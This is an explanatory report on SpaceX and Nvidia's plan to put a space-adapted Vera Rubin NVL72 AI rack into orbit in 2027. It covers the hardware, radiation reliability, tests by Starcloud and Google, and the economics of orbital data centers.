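# SpaceX's plan to launch Nvidia NVL72 AI supercomputers into orbit in 2027

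## What is to be launched, and what the October 2026 reports said

SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and satellite company, and the AI chip designer Nvidia plan to put an AI supercomputer into low Earth orbit in 2027. Musk estimates that it will launch in the last quarter, but Nvidia has given no firm delivery date, according to TechSpot's *Nvidia's Kyber Galaxy is a space-ready Vera Rubin NVL72*. The machine is a space version of the Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack in which 72 GPUs, the processors that do most of the arithmetic in training and running AI models, work as one computer. It will travel on AI1, the first-generation satellite of Starmind, a constellation of up to one million computing satellites that SpaceX has proposed. No computer of this class has flown in space. SpaceXAI, which develops the Grok models, is in charge of the project. Channel Insider's *SpaceXAI and Nvidia Take AI Into Orbit*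 (2026) describes it as the combined SpaceX and xAI organization. Musk expects a larger deployment in 2028.

Low Earth orbit extends up to about 2,000 km above the ground. A satellite there circles the planet in roughly an hour and a half to two hours, and on most paths it spends part of each orbit in the Earth's shadow, where its solar panels produce nothing. A sun-synchronous orbit can largely avoid this. The satellite passes close to both poles, and the pull of the Earth's equatorial bulge turns the plane of its orbit by about one degree a day, matching the Earth's movement around the Sun. The plane therefore keeps the same angle to the Sun all year. In a dawn-dusk orbit, the sun-synchronous version that follows the line between day and night, the satellite stays in sunlight almost all the time. This matters for the Starmind satellites because, TechSpot reported, they will run entirely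 on solar power.

Such a computer does two kinds of work, training and inference. Training makes an AI model by adjusting billions or trillions of numbers, called parameters, until the model performs well. For the largest models, this occupies many thousands of GPUs for weeks or months. Inference runs the finished model to produce answers. Nvidia has mostly inference in mind for orbit. In its announcement of December 1, 2026, Nvidia proposed that orbital data centers (satellites whose main job is computing) take over inference work from Earth and process images and other sensor data near the satellites that collect them.

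### Inside an NVL72 rack

On the ground, an NVL72 is a cabinet about 2.3 m tall and a little over 1 m deep. It weighs about 1,800 kg, according to Pixel Magazine's *SpaceX quer pôr um super-rack Nvidia em órbita já para o ano* (2026), and holds 18 compute trays and nine switch trays. In the current generation, each compute tray has four Rubin GPUs and two Vera CPUs, for a total of 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs. Network cards in the same trays carry data to and from the rest of the data center.

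A CPU is a general-purpose processor. In this rack, it handles the steps that happen outside the model, such as when an AI agent searches a database or runs a program it has just written. The GPUs take over again when the model has to produce more text, so slow CPUs leave expensive GPUs idle. Nvidia (2026) emphasized this point in its August 24 release, which also announced the Starmind satellite.

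The rack differs from a stack of servers in having fast connections between its GPUs. Large models do not fit on one GPU, so they have to be split across several. For example, a model with a trillion parameters, at four bits per parameter, needs about 500 gigabytes for its parameters alone, while a Rubin GPU has 288 gigabytes of memory. The GPUs must exchange intermediate results many times for every token, the word or fragment of a word that a model produces at each step. On an ordinary network, they would spend much of their time waiting for these results.

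Nvidia uses NVLink to reduce this delay. Each GPU connects directly to the chips in the nine switch trays, and through them to any of the other 71 GPUs. By Nvidia's specifications, a Rubin GPU reads its own memory at 19.2 terabytes per second and can exchange data with the others at 3 terabytes per second, which adds up to 216 terabytes per second across the rack. The rack's external connections total 32.4 terabytes per second, less than a sixth as much. A model therefore runs far more smoothly within one rack than across two, and 72 GPUs on a single satellite are not equivalent to 72 satellites with one GPU each.

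The 72 GPUs together have 20.7 terabytes of memory, and Nvidia gives their peak speed for inference as 3,600 petaflops, where one petaflop is a million billion arithmetic operations per second. That figure assumes NVFP4, a format that represents each number in four bits, and "sparse" arithmetic, in which the chip skips some of the zeros in a calculation. With 16-bit numbers and no skipping, the same rack reaches 288 petaflops. The larger figure is valid, since much inference now runs at low precision, but comparing one generation's four-bit peak with another's 16-bit peak is meaningless.

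Almost all the electricity that enters the chips leaves them as heat, and at this density flowing air cannot remove it fast enough, so the Vera Rubin rack is cooled by liquid. Its trays have no cables, fans or hoses. The coolant enters the rack at 45 °C, a temperature chosen because outdoor air is cooler than that nearly everywhere. A data center can therefore cool the returning liquid with outside air, which lets Nvidia promise operators a site without chillers. In orbit there is no outside air, so the liquid has to carry its heat to radiators, which are panels that emit it as infrared light.

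The rack probably draws between 120 and 180 kW, though published figures are poor. Pixel Magazine gives 120 kW. Nvidia's specifications for the Vera Rubin rack don't include its power draw, but they describe a model data center in which 100 megawatts supply 40,000 Rubin GPUs. That comes to 2.5 kW per GPU, or 180 kW for each group of 72. The rack alone should draw less than that, because the 100 megawatts presumably also feed networking, storage and pumps. But if it drew only 120 kW, a third of the site's electricity would be left for everything else, which seems like a lot for a site without chillers. Pixel Magazine may have taken its figure from the GB200 rack, which is two generations older and which people in the industry usually put at 120 kW. The actual draw will depend on how hard the operator runs the chips.

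An error of 60 kW per rack would affect the electricity bill of a ground data center, but on a satellite it could determine whether the computer can run at full speed, because SpaceX's published design has 210 kW of solar panels. Weight is less of a concern, since a Falcon 9, SpaceX's current main rocket, can lift up to 22,800 kg to low Earth orbit. That is more than twelve times the weight of an unmodified rack, though the satellite around the computer adds weight too.

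### Three generations of the same rack

"NVL72" refers to a set of 72 GPUs joined by NVLink, not to a particular chip. Nvidia also sells an NVL4, which has four. Three generations of chips have come in the 72-GPU form. The first, GB200, is short for Grace Blackwell, the names of its CPU and GPU. GB300 keeps the Grace CPU and uses an improved Blackwell GPU. Vera Rubin, which Nvidia began shipping in 2026, replaces both the CPU and the GPU.

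| | GB200 NVL72 | GB300 NVL72 | Vera Rubin NVL72 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year of introduction | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
| GPUs | 72 Blackwell | 72 Blackwell Ultra | 72 Rubin |
| CPUs | 36 Grace | 36 Grace | 36 Vera |
| GPU memory | about 13 TB | about 20 TB | 20.7 TB |
| Peak speed (four-bit, sparse) | about 1,400 petaflops | about 1,400 petaflops | 3,600 petaflops |
| Power draw | about 120 kW | about 130–140 kW | no figure in Nvidia's specifications; probably 120–180 kW |

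The memory and speed figures for Vera Rubin are Nvidia's current specifications. Those for the two older racks are round numbers in general circulation.

On paper, a Vera Rubin rack is about two and a half times as fast as a GB200 rack. Nvidia advertises much larger gains in practice. It says the new rack can produce up to ten times as many tokens per megawatt, at a tenth of the cost per token, and can train "mixture-of-experts" models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, with a quarter of the GPUs. Nvidia sells the racks and chose these comparisons itself. The inference figures come from a single model, Kimi K2 Thinking, with inputs of about 32,000 tokens and outputs of about 8,000, and the training figure is a projection for a model of ten trillion parameters. Nvidia says the numbers may change.

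Output per megawatt is the figure that matters most for a satellite, even if the real gain is much smaller than Nvidia claims. An operator on the ground can buy more electricity to increase output, but a satellite has only the panels it was launched with, so a chip that produces more tokens per watt raises the output of the whole spacecraft. If Nvidia's best case held in orbit, the same satellite could produce ten times as much text with Vera Rubin chips as with GB200 chips, so it matters which of the two is launched.

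### The GB200 label

News reports in October 2026 said that SpaceX planned to launch the GB200 NVL72, but their basis is unclear. A search of news coverage in English, Spanish, Russian and Chinese found neither the October articles nor any statement in which SpaceX or Nvidia proposed to fly a GB200. Such a statement may still exist, but it would have contradicted what both companies had been telling the public since the summer.

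Nvidia's space plans already centered on the newer Vera Rubin chips in the spring. On March 16, Nvidia (2026) introduced the Space-1 Vera Rubin Module, a smaller computer for spacecraft. On August 24, Nvidia stated in a release that the first Starmind satellite would use an "optimized NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 rack-scale system". Musk posted on X the same day that the two companies had designed "a space-optimized Vera Rubin NVL72 system", as quoted in OODA Loop's *SpaceX orbital data center launch moved up to 2027, Musk says*. Nvidia and Musk had therefore both named the same machine some weeks before October.

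The coverage closest to the October claim appeared in Russia on September 14, after Musk again wrote on X that SpaceX would launch Nvidia supercomputers in 2027. Карымова (2026), in *Маск анонсировал вывод суперкомпьютеров Nvidia на орбиту в 2027 году*, reported for the news site Vesti that the computers would be Vera Rubin NVL72s and that Musk had not yet explained how SpaceX would install them in space. Lenta.ru's *SpaceX запустит суперкомпьютеры Nvidia в космос* (2026) shortened the name to "VR NVL72". If the October reports came from this post or similar ones, someone changed the hardware generation in the retelling.

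That would have been an easy mistake. All three racks have names ending in "NVL72", the GB200 was the first of them, and "VR" means little to readers who don't follow Nvidia's products, many of whom would take it for virtual reality. SpaceX may also have contributed to the confusion. In June it compared the size of its planned satellite to one GB300 rack, and a hurried writer could have thought the satellite would carry that rack. The Decoder's *SpaceX’s ambitious compute goals could require over two million Nvidia Rubin GPUs* reported that SpaceX's Colossus clusters on the ground run on H100, GB200 and GB300 systems, so SpaceX does use the GB200, though it has not announced any for orbit. These are guesses, and there is no evidence to choose between them.

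The choice of label matters little because the companies' later statements supersede it. On December 1 Nvidia named the space version Kyber Galaxy and again identified the computer inside it as a Vera Rubin NVL72. Musk endorsed the design in the same release.

The space version, Kyber Galaxy, has the same chips as the ground rack, 72 Rubin GPUs and 36 Vera CPUs connected by NVLink, but a different cabinet. According to TechSpot, it weighs about half a metric ton and is about a third the size of the ground rack. Nvidia has not disclosed how much power it will draw, so nobody outside the two companies can tell whether it will reach 3,600 petaflops in orbit or whether its chips could reach that speed only on the ground.

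## From November 2025: the first AI chips in orbit and the radiation tests

The closest thing so far to a flight test of Nvidia's data-center hardware began on November 2, 2025, when a SpaceX Falcon 9 launched Starcloud-1, a small satellite from the American startup Starcloud. It carried an H100, the GPU that many AI companies used to train large models from 2023 on. *Starcloud raised $250mn for orbital AI data centres* (Dina, 2026) calls this H100 the first data-center-grade GPU to reach orbit. Most AI chips flown earlier were "edge" processors, low-power parts of the kind used in drones and cameras.

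### Starcloud-1

The satellite weighs 60 kg, according to The Next Web's *Starcloud raises $170M at a $1.1B valuation to build data centres*. Data Center Frontier's *Starcloud Launches Orbital AI Data Center With NVIDIA H100 GPU* compares its size to a dorm-room refrigerator. It runs on roughly 1 kW, less than most electric kettles use. Starcloud's chief executive, Philip Johnston, conceded in McKinsey's *The case for data centers in space* that "calling it a data center is a stretch".

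In December 2025 the satellite trained a language model and ran another, which Starcloud lists as firsts for a spacecraft. It trained NanoGPT, a teaching program by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, on the complete works of Shakespeare. This exercise usually produces a model with about ten million parameters and takes a few minutes on one data-center GPU. If Starcloud used something close to that, the result shows that the chip, its memory and its software work together in orbit, but is only weak evidence that they could train a commercial model, which can be 100,000 times larger. Starcloud describes the other model as "a version of Gemini", while Data Center Frontier identifies it as Gemma, Google's family of small models that anyone can download. The satellite has since done paid work, processing images from Capella Space's radar satellites.

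The H100 seems to have held up well. In Sequoia Capital's *Greetings, Earthlings*, a podcast recorded a few months after the launch, Johnston said the chip had not yet had a fault that required a restart, but that the power delivery and solid-state drives might need more attention. Starcloud-1 also carries four other Nvidia GPUs, and The Next Web reported that one of them, an A6000, failed during launch.

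The H100 could compute for only part of those few months. Starcloud had submerged the electronics in a material that absorbs heat by melting, and Johnston said the system could not run continuously that way. The material has to solidify again before the next session. It is also unclear how long the H100 kept working after the podcast. Sonik's *STARCLOUD-1*, a page from a network of radio stations that track satellites, lists signals as late as November 7, 2026, a year after launch. These signals show that the satellite's radio and power supply still worked, but it could have sent them without a working GPU.

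The launch of Starcloud's next satellite has been delayed. The Next Web's report on the company's March funding round gave October 2026 as the launch date for Starcloud-2. Dina reported that by August the company had booked two 8 kW Starcloud-2 satellites on shared flights in 2027.

### Other computers that have flown

China had already put more AI computing into orbit in May 2025, spread over 12 satellites. They were the first of the Three-Body Computing Constellation, a project of the company ADA Space and the research institute Zhejiang Lab. The developers said each satellite could perform up to 744 trillion operations per second, and all twelve together 5,000 trillion. An H100 performs 2,000 to 4,000 trillion operations per second with 8-bit numbers, depending on whether it skips zeros, so the twelve satellites together equal between one and three H100s. The comparison is rough because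 the developers didn't say what kind of operation they were counting.

The planned Chinese constellation would have about 2,800 satellites, but the links between them are too slow for them to work together like the GPUs in an NVL72. Each laser link carries up to 100 gigabits (12.5 gigabytes) per second, while a Rubin GPU exchanges data with its neighbors well over 200 times as fast. The Chinese design suits jobs that each satellite can do separately, such as picking out the useful parts of an image to send to Earth.

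An older experiment is more relevant to reliability. From 2017 to 2019, Hewlett Packard Enterprise ran ordinary servers on the International Space Station, using software to slow or pause them when conditions got bad. The processors survived, but nine of the 20 solid-state drives failed. The servers were inside the pressurized cabin with astronauts nearby, so conditions were easier than they would be on a satellite. The drive failures and Johnston's remark about drives suggest that the GPUs may not be the first parts to fail on an AI1 satellite.

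### How radiation harms a chip

The radiation in low Earth orbit is mostly fast protons, with some heavier atomic nuclei. The Earth's magnetic field traps many of the protons. Others come from the Sun, and the most energetic particles, galactic cosmic rays, come from outside the solar system.

Some radiation damage is gradual. Each particle that passes through a chip leaves a little energy behind. Engineers call the accumulated energy the "total dose" and measure it in rads, where one rad is a hundredth of a joule per kilogram of material. Electric charge becomes trapped in the chip's insulating layers and builds up, causing transistors to leak current or switch at the wrong voltage. Eventually the chip makes errors or stops working, so the total dose limits how long a part can last in orbit.

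A single particle can also cause an immediate error. It knocks electrons loose along its track, and if enough charge reaches a memory cell, a stored 0 becomes a 1 or the reverse. The effect depends on which bit flips. In the common 16-bit format, flipping the last bit of the number 0.5 changes it by about 0.0005, which no user of a language model would notice. Flipping the highest bit of its exponent turns it into 32,768. A flip in a program instruction or a memory address can freeze the processor until someone restarts it.

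Johnston argues that GPU work is naturally resilient to such errors. A chatbot asked twice for a poem writes two different poems of equal quality, so one flipped bit in most parts of the calculation makes no difference. This argument is fair for poems but less reassuring when the model is writing code or copying a bank account number. A flip in a stored parameter also affects every later answer until the operator reloads the model. Engineers call an error that changes a result without triggering any alarm "silent data corruption". It can be worse than a crash, which the operator would at least notice.

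Latch-up is the most destructive effect. The layers of silicon in an ordinary chip form an unwanted switch between the power supply and ground. The switch is normally off, but a particle can turn it on, and it then stays on until the power is cut. This has to happen quickly, because the current rushing through a tiny area can burn it out within a fraction of a second. Heavy nuclei trigger latch-up more readily than protons do because they leave much denser tracks. The core of a modern GPU runs below 1 volt, which makes it harder for the switch to stay on, but power regulators and drive controllers run at higher voltages.

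### The defences

Satellite builders have traditionally bought radiation-hardened chips. *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (2026) rules them out for AI because they are expensive, slower, and several manufacturing generations behind. Johnston puts the performance gap at a factor of 100 or more. SpaceX's Starlink satellites use hardened chips, but a satellite meant to compete with data centers on the ground can't give up that much speed, so it has to use commercial chips and protect them in other ways.

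Shielding reduces the total dose by stopping slower particles. Estimates for AI satellites are often based on shielding equivalent to 10 mm of aluminum, which weighs 27 kg per square meter. A box with an outer surface of four square meters would need about 110 kg of it, a noticeable addition to a half-metric-ton computer, though the satellite's own structure can provide some of the shielding. Faster particles pass through that thickness; a 67-million-electronvolt proton travels about 18 mm in aluminum before it stops, and cosmic rays go much further.

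Error-correcting memory handles many of the remaining bit flips. It stores extra check bits with each block of data, usually enough to repair one wrong bit and detect two. A second flip may land in the same block before the first is repaired, so the system regularly reads through its memory and repairs errors, which is called scrubbing. Data center GPUs already have error correction because flips also happen on the ground. However, it protects stored data, not the circuits that do the arithmetic, which particles can also strike.

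When a fault gets through, the operator can restart the affected chip and resume from a checkpoint, a saved copy of the job's state. Running a calculation on three units and taking the majority answer catches silent errors, but it triples the power used, which is reasonable for the small computer that steers the satellite but far too much for a 72-GPU rack. *AI Infrastructure in Space* (2026) recommends combining error correction and scrubbing for memory, duplicating only critical calculations, saving checkpoints for long jobs, and checking that the output is plausible. It also proposes that the software adapt to the orbit. Satellites at these heights regularly cross the South Atlantic Anomaly, a region off Brazil where the trapped protons come unusually close to the Earth, and the software could scrub memory and save checkpoints more often there.

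### Google's proton-beam tests

The best public numbers on how a modern AI chip copes with radiation come from Google's Project Suncatcher, a research project on AI computing with fleets of satellites that fly close together. Agüera y Arcas, Beals and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design*, tested Trillium, a version of the TPU, which is Google's own alternative to the GPU. (They also estimated that launch prices would have to fall to about $200 per kg for such a system to compete on cost.)

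The team took a TPU and its host server to a cyclotron at the University of California, Davis, and aimed a beam of 67-million-electronvolt protons at the chip while it ran at full power. The beam was 8 cm wide, enough to cover the processor and the stacks of high-bandwidth memory beside it. The team aimed it from below because the main heatsink on top of the chip would have blocked it. During the exposure, the chip ran memory tests, arithmetic tests and a complete transformer, the type of model behind chatbots.

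For a sun-synchronous orbit, behind shielding equivalent to 10 mm of aluminum, the team calculated a dose of about 150 rad a year, or 750 rad over a five-year mission. The memory was the first component to show irregularities, starting at 2,000 rad, almost three times the mission dose. Everything else kept working up to 15,000 rad, the highest dose the team tried and 20 times the mission dose. Only one chip was tested to that level, and a beam delivers in minutes or hours the dose a chip would receive over years in orbit, so the test leaves out the effects of ordinary aging. Even so, total dose looks unlikely to end a five-year mission if the shielding is as thick as Google assumed.

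Momentary errors were more frequent. The transformer produced a wrong result without signaling an error about once per 17 rad, or about once every six weeks per chip at the orbital dose. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues put this at roughly one failure per three million answers, if a chip gives one answer a second. They consider that rate probably acceptable for inference but leave open whether it is for training. The memory had an error that its correction codes could not fix once per 44 rad.

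These results don't apply directly to Nvidia's chips. Sensitivity to radiation depends on the manufacturing process and circuit design. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues note that chips had been getting less sensitive with each generation, but that this trend does not hold beyond the 5-nanometer process, and Rubin uses a newer one. Rubin's memory is also different and much larger, at 288 gigabytes compared with Trillium's 32. More memory means more places where radiation can cause errors, though better error correction could outweigh that. A proton beam also doesn't reproduce the heavy nuclei in cosmic rays, and the paper gives no rate for latch-up, a fault that heavy nuclei are especially likely to cause.

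Starcloud did test the effects of heavy nuclei on its chips. Johnston told Sequoia Capital that the company took them twice to a proton accelerator in Knoxville and once to a heavy-ion accelerator at Brookhaven National Laboratory, simulating five years of radiation in 24 hours. Those results would reveal more about Nvidia hardware than Google's results do, but Starcloud treats them as a trade secret. Nvidia claims its own space system tolerates radiation, but a search turned up no published figure for how often its GPUs would fail in orbit. Google is moving on to flight tests. In November 2026 it ordered a launch for Suncatcher satellites on Blue Origin's New Glenn rocket (Jewett, 2026, *Google Orders Heavy-Lift Launch for Project Suncatcher from Blue Origin*).

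### From one chip to 72

A fault rate that is harmless for one chip can be a nuisance for a job that needs 72 of them at once. If radiation interrupts each GPU once every N days on average, and the GPUs fail independently, the shared job stops once every N/72 days on average. That is every five days if N is 360, and every day if N is 72.

Google's results can supply trial values for N. The table treats each Rubin GPU as a Trillium TPU and each of the rack's 36 CPUs as Google's host server. The doses come from Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, and the times are calculated from a dose rate of 150 rad a year.

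| Fault | Dose per event | One unit | Whole rack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent wrong result | about 17 rad | every 41 days | every 14 hours |
| Memory error beyond correction | about 44 rad | every 107 days | every 36 hours |
| Crash of the AI chip | about 5,000 rad | every 33 years | every 5 to 6 months |
| Host crash, from its processor | about 450 rad | every 3 years | every 30 days |
| Host crash, from its memory | about 400 rad | every 2.7 years | every 27 days |

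Memory errors would cause most of the stops. With a stop every 36 hours on average, a job using the whole rack would have about a 50% chance of running for a day without interruption and about a 1% chance of running for a week.

Faults interrupt GPU jobs much less often on the ground. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s in 2024, it counted 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one per GPU every 2,100 days, including faults of every kind. At that rate, faults would stop a 72-GPU job about once a month.

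Checkpoints make the orbital interruption rate tolerable for training. A standard rule puts the best interval between checkpoints at the square root of 2 × C × M, where C is the time needed to save one and M is the average time between interruptions. If saving takes five minutes and an interruption comes every 36 hours, the rack should save about every two and a half hours. It would then lose about 7% of its time, half to saving and half to repeating lost work, plus whatever the restarts take. Inference would lose only about half a percent if reloading the model and resending unfinished requests took ten minutes every 36 hours. Smaller models would lose even less, because one that fits on eight GPUs could run as nine separate copies, each interrupted only every 13 days.

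Silent errors are harder to deal with, at least in training. Training continues when one occurs, so the wrong number can enter the model's parameters, and the next checkpoint then saves it.

All these figures could be very inaccurate. If memory errors increase in proportion to the amount of memory, a rack of Rubin chips, which have nine times as much memory, would have an error every four hours, and inference would lose about 4% of its time to ten-minute restarts. If Nvidia's error correction is better than Google's, the rack might run for weeks without a restart.

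Starcloud-1's clean record is weak evidence of how reliable a 72-chip system would be, because it comes from one chip. Suppose its H100 had computed for 120 days without needing a restart, which is generous for a chip that couldn't run continuously. A chip that fails every 40 days on average would still have a 5% chance of such a run, and 72 chips with that failure rate would stop a shared job every 13 hours on average. The orbit was also different. Sonik lists Starcloud-1 at about 500 km on a path tilted 45.4° to the equator, so it never goes near the poles. A sun-synchronous satellite crosses the polar regions on every orbit, and the Earth's magnetic field gives less protection there against cosmic rays and particles from the Sun.

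### Failures that nobody can repair

A restart fixes most of the faults in the table. When a part breaks for good in a data center on the ground, a technician replaces it. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues say this isn't feasible in space and that spare hardware is the simplest substitute. Starcloud doesn't plan robotic repairs for its first few generations. Johnston told McKinsey that the software will bypass anything that fails and that the company can't recover.

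Bypassing works best with many satellites, since another one can take over the work. The first AI1 will have no other satellite to do this, although computers on the ground could take over. Within the rack, the operator could keep some GPUs in reserve. With four GPUs to a tray, holding back two of the 18 trays would leave 64 GPUs for daily use and reduce computing power by 11% from the first day. If the operator instead used all 72 and 3% of the remaining GPUs failed permanently each year, about 62 would be left after five years. Long before then, the operator would have to rearrange any model split across all 72 to run on fewer chips.

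A failure in the main coolant pump or the power converter can shut down every GPU, so the builders need to duplicate those parts or make them exceptionally reliable. A chip can also fail during launch, as happened to an A6000, one of the five GPUs on Starcloud-1.

Kyber Galaxy has 72 GPUs, each far faster than an H100. In 16-bit calculations that don't skip zeros, an H100 reaches at most about 1 petaflop, and the whole Vera Rubin rack reaches 288. The rack also has about 260 times as much memory. Starcloud-1 ran on 1 kW and had to pause to cool down, while the ground version of the rack probably draws 120 to 180 kW continuously. With only one H100, Starcloud-1 could not test the fast connections that let 72 GPUs work as one computer. The 8 kW Starcloud-2 satellites would be an intermediate step, but they are also due in 2027, so SpaceX may have to launch before it can learn much from them.

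## January to May 2026: why SpaceX turned to computing in orbit

SpaceX had no AI business of its own when it launched Starcloud-1. On February 2, 2026, it acquired xAI, the company Musk had founded in 2023 that develops Grok. xAI had bought the social network X the year before, so the deal put Musk's rockets, satellites, AI models and social network into one company. Scientific American reported a combined value of $1.25 trillion.

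Musk gave his reasons in a memo, which SatNow's *SpaceX Officially Announced the Acquisition of Elon Musk's Startup xAI* reprinted. He wrote that electricity demand for AI "simply cannot be met with terrestrial solutions" without hardship for communities and the environment. He saw space as the only place where AI could keep growing in the long term. A few days earlier, SpaceX had applied for a US license for up to one million computing satellites.

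SpaceX also had financial reasons. Its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the June version of the prospectus for its stock market listing, includes accounts recast to cover xAI. The AI business lost $6.4 billion in 2025 on revenue of $3.2 billion, while the Starlink business made an operating profit of $4.4 billion. AI also accounted for $12.7 billion of the group's $20.7 billion in capital spending. DeepLearning.AI observed in *xAI Blasts Off* that the merger gave xAI's research access to more financing. Analysts at the consultancy Forrester, in *SpaceX’s Million‑Satellite Ambition*, thought SpaceX was packaging a story for investors before the listing.

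SpaceX also needs cargo for Starship, the large, fully reusable rocket it is developing. The current version should carry 100 metric tons per flight, and SpaceX wants to launch several times a day. That would be far more capacity than satellite operators have ever needed. SpaceX had a smaller surplus with Falcon 9 and created Starlink partly to use it. Musk told employees that AI satellites would be a "forcing function" for making Starship rapidly reusable, TechSpot reported. The need for cargo and the push for reusability help explain why SpaceX committed to the plan before anyone had run a full rack of GPUs in space.

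### The argument from limits on Earth

Musk made the case at length on February 5, in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and John Collison, the president of the payments company Stripe. He predicted that space would be by far the cheapest place for AI within 36 months, perhaps 30, according to the transcript on Collison's podcast, Cheeky Pint. Fortune reported his forecast that AI would be mainly a space-based business by the start of the next decade (Ma, 2026).

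The argument for computing in orbit has four premises: demand for AI computing will keep growing; power, land and permits will limit data centers on Earth; sunlight in orbit is plentiful; and launch will become cheap.

Demand for AI computing was strong in the spring of 2026. In May Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month through May 2029 for use of about 325,000 Nvidia GPUs on the ground. Either side can cancel with 90 days' notice after the first three months, so the contract is better evidence of demand in 2026 than in 2029. SpaceX told investors that if AI growth slowed, existing data centers on Earth might be enough.

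Musk said, correctly, that a solar panel produces about five times as much power in space as on the ground. Above the atmosphere, a square meter facing the Sun receives about 1,360 watts, and in a dawn-dusk orbit it does so almost all the time. On the ground it receives about 1,000 watts at noon under a clear sky, but the average over the year at a good site is roughly a quarter of that, or 250 watts. The average in orbit is therefore about 5.4 times as high. The satellite also needs far less battery capacity because it has no nights.

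People disagree most about the limits on Earth. SpaceX's best evidence is that US electricity generation grew by only 0.1% a year from 2008 to 2023 and by less than 3% a year from 2023 to 2025. SpaceX also cites industry estimates that US computing needed 62 gigawatts in 2025, while "power generation" was 49 gigawatts. The 49 gigawatts can't be total US generation, which averages about 500, so SpaceX presumably means the supply available to data centers. SpaceX doesn't explain in its prospectus how the unmet demand was measured.

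Local opposition adds to the delays. Residents object to data centers over noise, water use and electricity bills. Data Center Watch, a research project that follows these disputes, counted $64 billion of US projects that local opponents blocked or delayed between May 2024 and March 2025, including $18 billion of projects that were blocked.

But slow growth in the past is weak evidence of a limit. US electricity generation stayed flat largely because demand did, as buildings and appliances became more efficient. In the 1950s and 1960s, generation grew by around 7% a year. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called flat output a policy choice that the country could change, and blamed both regulation and economics for the lack of construction.

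SpaceX's own data centers may be the strongest evidence against Musk's premise. The company brought the first cluster of Colossus, its Memphis data center, online in 122 days inside an old factory, and the first cluster of Colossus II in 91 days. SpaceX cites an industry benchmark of about two years for a new 100-megawatt site. It was faster partly because it generated electricity on site, mostly with gas turbines, and so didn't have to wait for a large grid connection. The Colossus sites now supply about one gigawatt of computing. Matching that in orbit would take more than 8,000 AI1 satellites, which average 120 kW of computing power each, according to SpaceX's *STARMIND* page.

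Off-grid gas is also limited, because turbine makers have order backlogs of several years. SpaceX lists the supply of turbines and gas among its risks. The turbines also pollute. In June 2025 the NAACP, a civil rights organization, threatened to sue xAI for running turbines in Memphis without air permits. About two weeks later the county granted a permit for 15 of them, so the opposition inconvenienced xAI but did not stop the project.

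AI companies can also afford expensive power. Anthropic pays the equivalent of a little over $5 per GPU per hour. If each GPU, with its share of networking and cooling, draws 2 kW, electricity at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour accounts for only 20 cents of that. Power would still be worth buying at three times the usual price, and many off-grid plants that look too expensive for ordinary customers make sense at that price.

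Solar power on the ground is the closest comparison, because it would use the same energy source without a rocket. Patel pointed out that the US has plenty of room for it, and Musk answered that permits were too hard to get and that growth on the ground would be too slow. To run 100 gigawatts of computing around the clock, a sunny site would need at least 400 gigawatts of panels, plus batteries. The world installed about 600 gigawatts of panels in 2024. The site would take up roughly 10,000 square kilometers, or about 0.1% of the contiguous United States. The US therefore has enough land, although Musk may be right that permits are a practical obstacle.

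Satellites avoid local fights over land and water, but SpaceX still needs federal approval for them and for every launch license. Under current rules, it also needs a waiver before a Starship can return from orbit to its launch site. In *Elon Musk is pushing to build data centers in space*, Goldman (2026) concluded in February that such satellites would not solve AI's power problems anytime soon.

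This evidence suggests that the limits on Earth are more likely to delay AI computing and raise its price than to cap its growth. They would become more serious if AI computing grew by 100 gigawatts a year, because the US would have to add a fifth of its present electricity output every year.

The premise about launch depends on Starship. SpaceX aims to cut the cost of reaching orbit by at least 99% from a historical average of $18,500 per kilogram. That would bring it to $185 or less, close to the $200 that Google's Suncatcher team considered necessary. The first Falcon 9 lowered the cost to about $2,700, so Starship has to reduce it by a further factor of about 15. By June 2026, Starship had made 12 test flights but had not yet begun delivering payloads to orbit. SpaceX told investors that AI satellites need a fully reusable Starship to be "economically compelling" at scale. Without one,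 it could still launch early AI satellites, but more slowly and at higher cost.

Musk's argument also depends on there being enough chips, since moving to orbit won't help if they run short before electricity does. SpaceX buys its GPUs order by order and told investors that computing in orbit at scale would require far more chips than it can currently get. In March it announced Terafab, a chip manufacturing project with Tesla that Intel joined in April. The project's long-term goal is to produce a terawatt of computing hardware a year, but neither Tesla nor Intel is obliged to stay in it.

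### How much SpaceX would have to launch

One million satellites at 120 kW each would supply 120 gigawatts, almost a quarter of average US electricity generation. SpaceX's most ambitious goal is to add 100 gigawatts every year. It assumes in its prospectus that each metric ton of satellite provides 100 kW of computing, so the goal would require a million tons of satellites a year. Via Satellite (2026) reported that the license application used the same figures but gave no deployment dates. Musk presented a 100 kW satellite called "AI Sat Mini" as the starting point in a March talk (SpaceNews, *SpaceX offers details on orbital data center satellites*).

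SpaceX's page gives 70 kW per ton for AI1, which makes the satellite more than 40% heavier than assumed. The table shows both cases, with 120 kW per satellite and 100 tons per Starship flight.

| Computing added per year | Satellites | Mass at 100 kW per ton | Mass at 70 kW per ton | Starship flights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 gigawatt | 8,300 | 10,000 tons | 14,000 tons | 100–140 |
| 10 gigawatts | 83,000 | 100,000 tons | 140,000 tons | 1,000–1,400 |
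| 100 gigawatts | 830,000 | 1 million tons | 1.4 million tons | 10,000–14,000 |

At the end of March 2026, about 12,700 active maneuverable satellites were in orbit, roughly 9,600 of them Starlinks. To reach 100 gigawatts a year, SpaceX would have to launch more than 12,700 satellites every week. All the world's rockets put about 2,600 tons into orbit in 2025, so a million tons would be nearly 400 times as much. SpaceX had launched about 7,400 tons in its entire history.

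In August, Ehsan (2026) reported in *Musk Says Nvidia Data Centers Hit Orbit in 2027* a higher average of 175 kW for AI1, which reduces the number of satellites to about 570,000 a year. Larger rockets would reduce the number of flights. In his memo, Musk imagined Starship launching every hour with 200 tons, or about 1.75 million tons a year, enough for 100 gigawatts at either weight.

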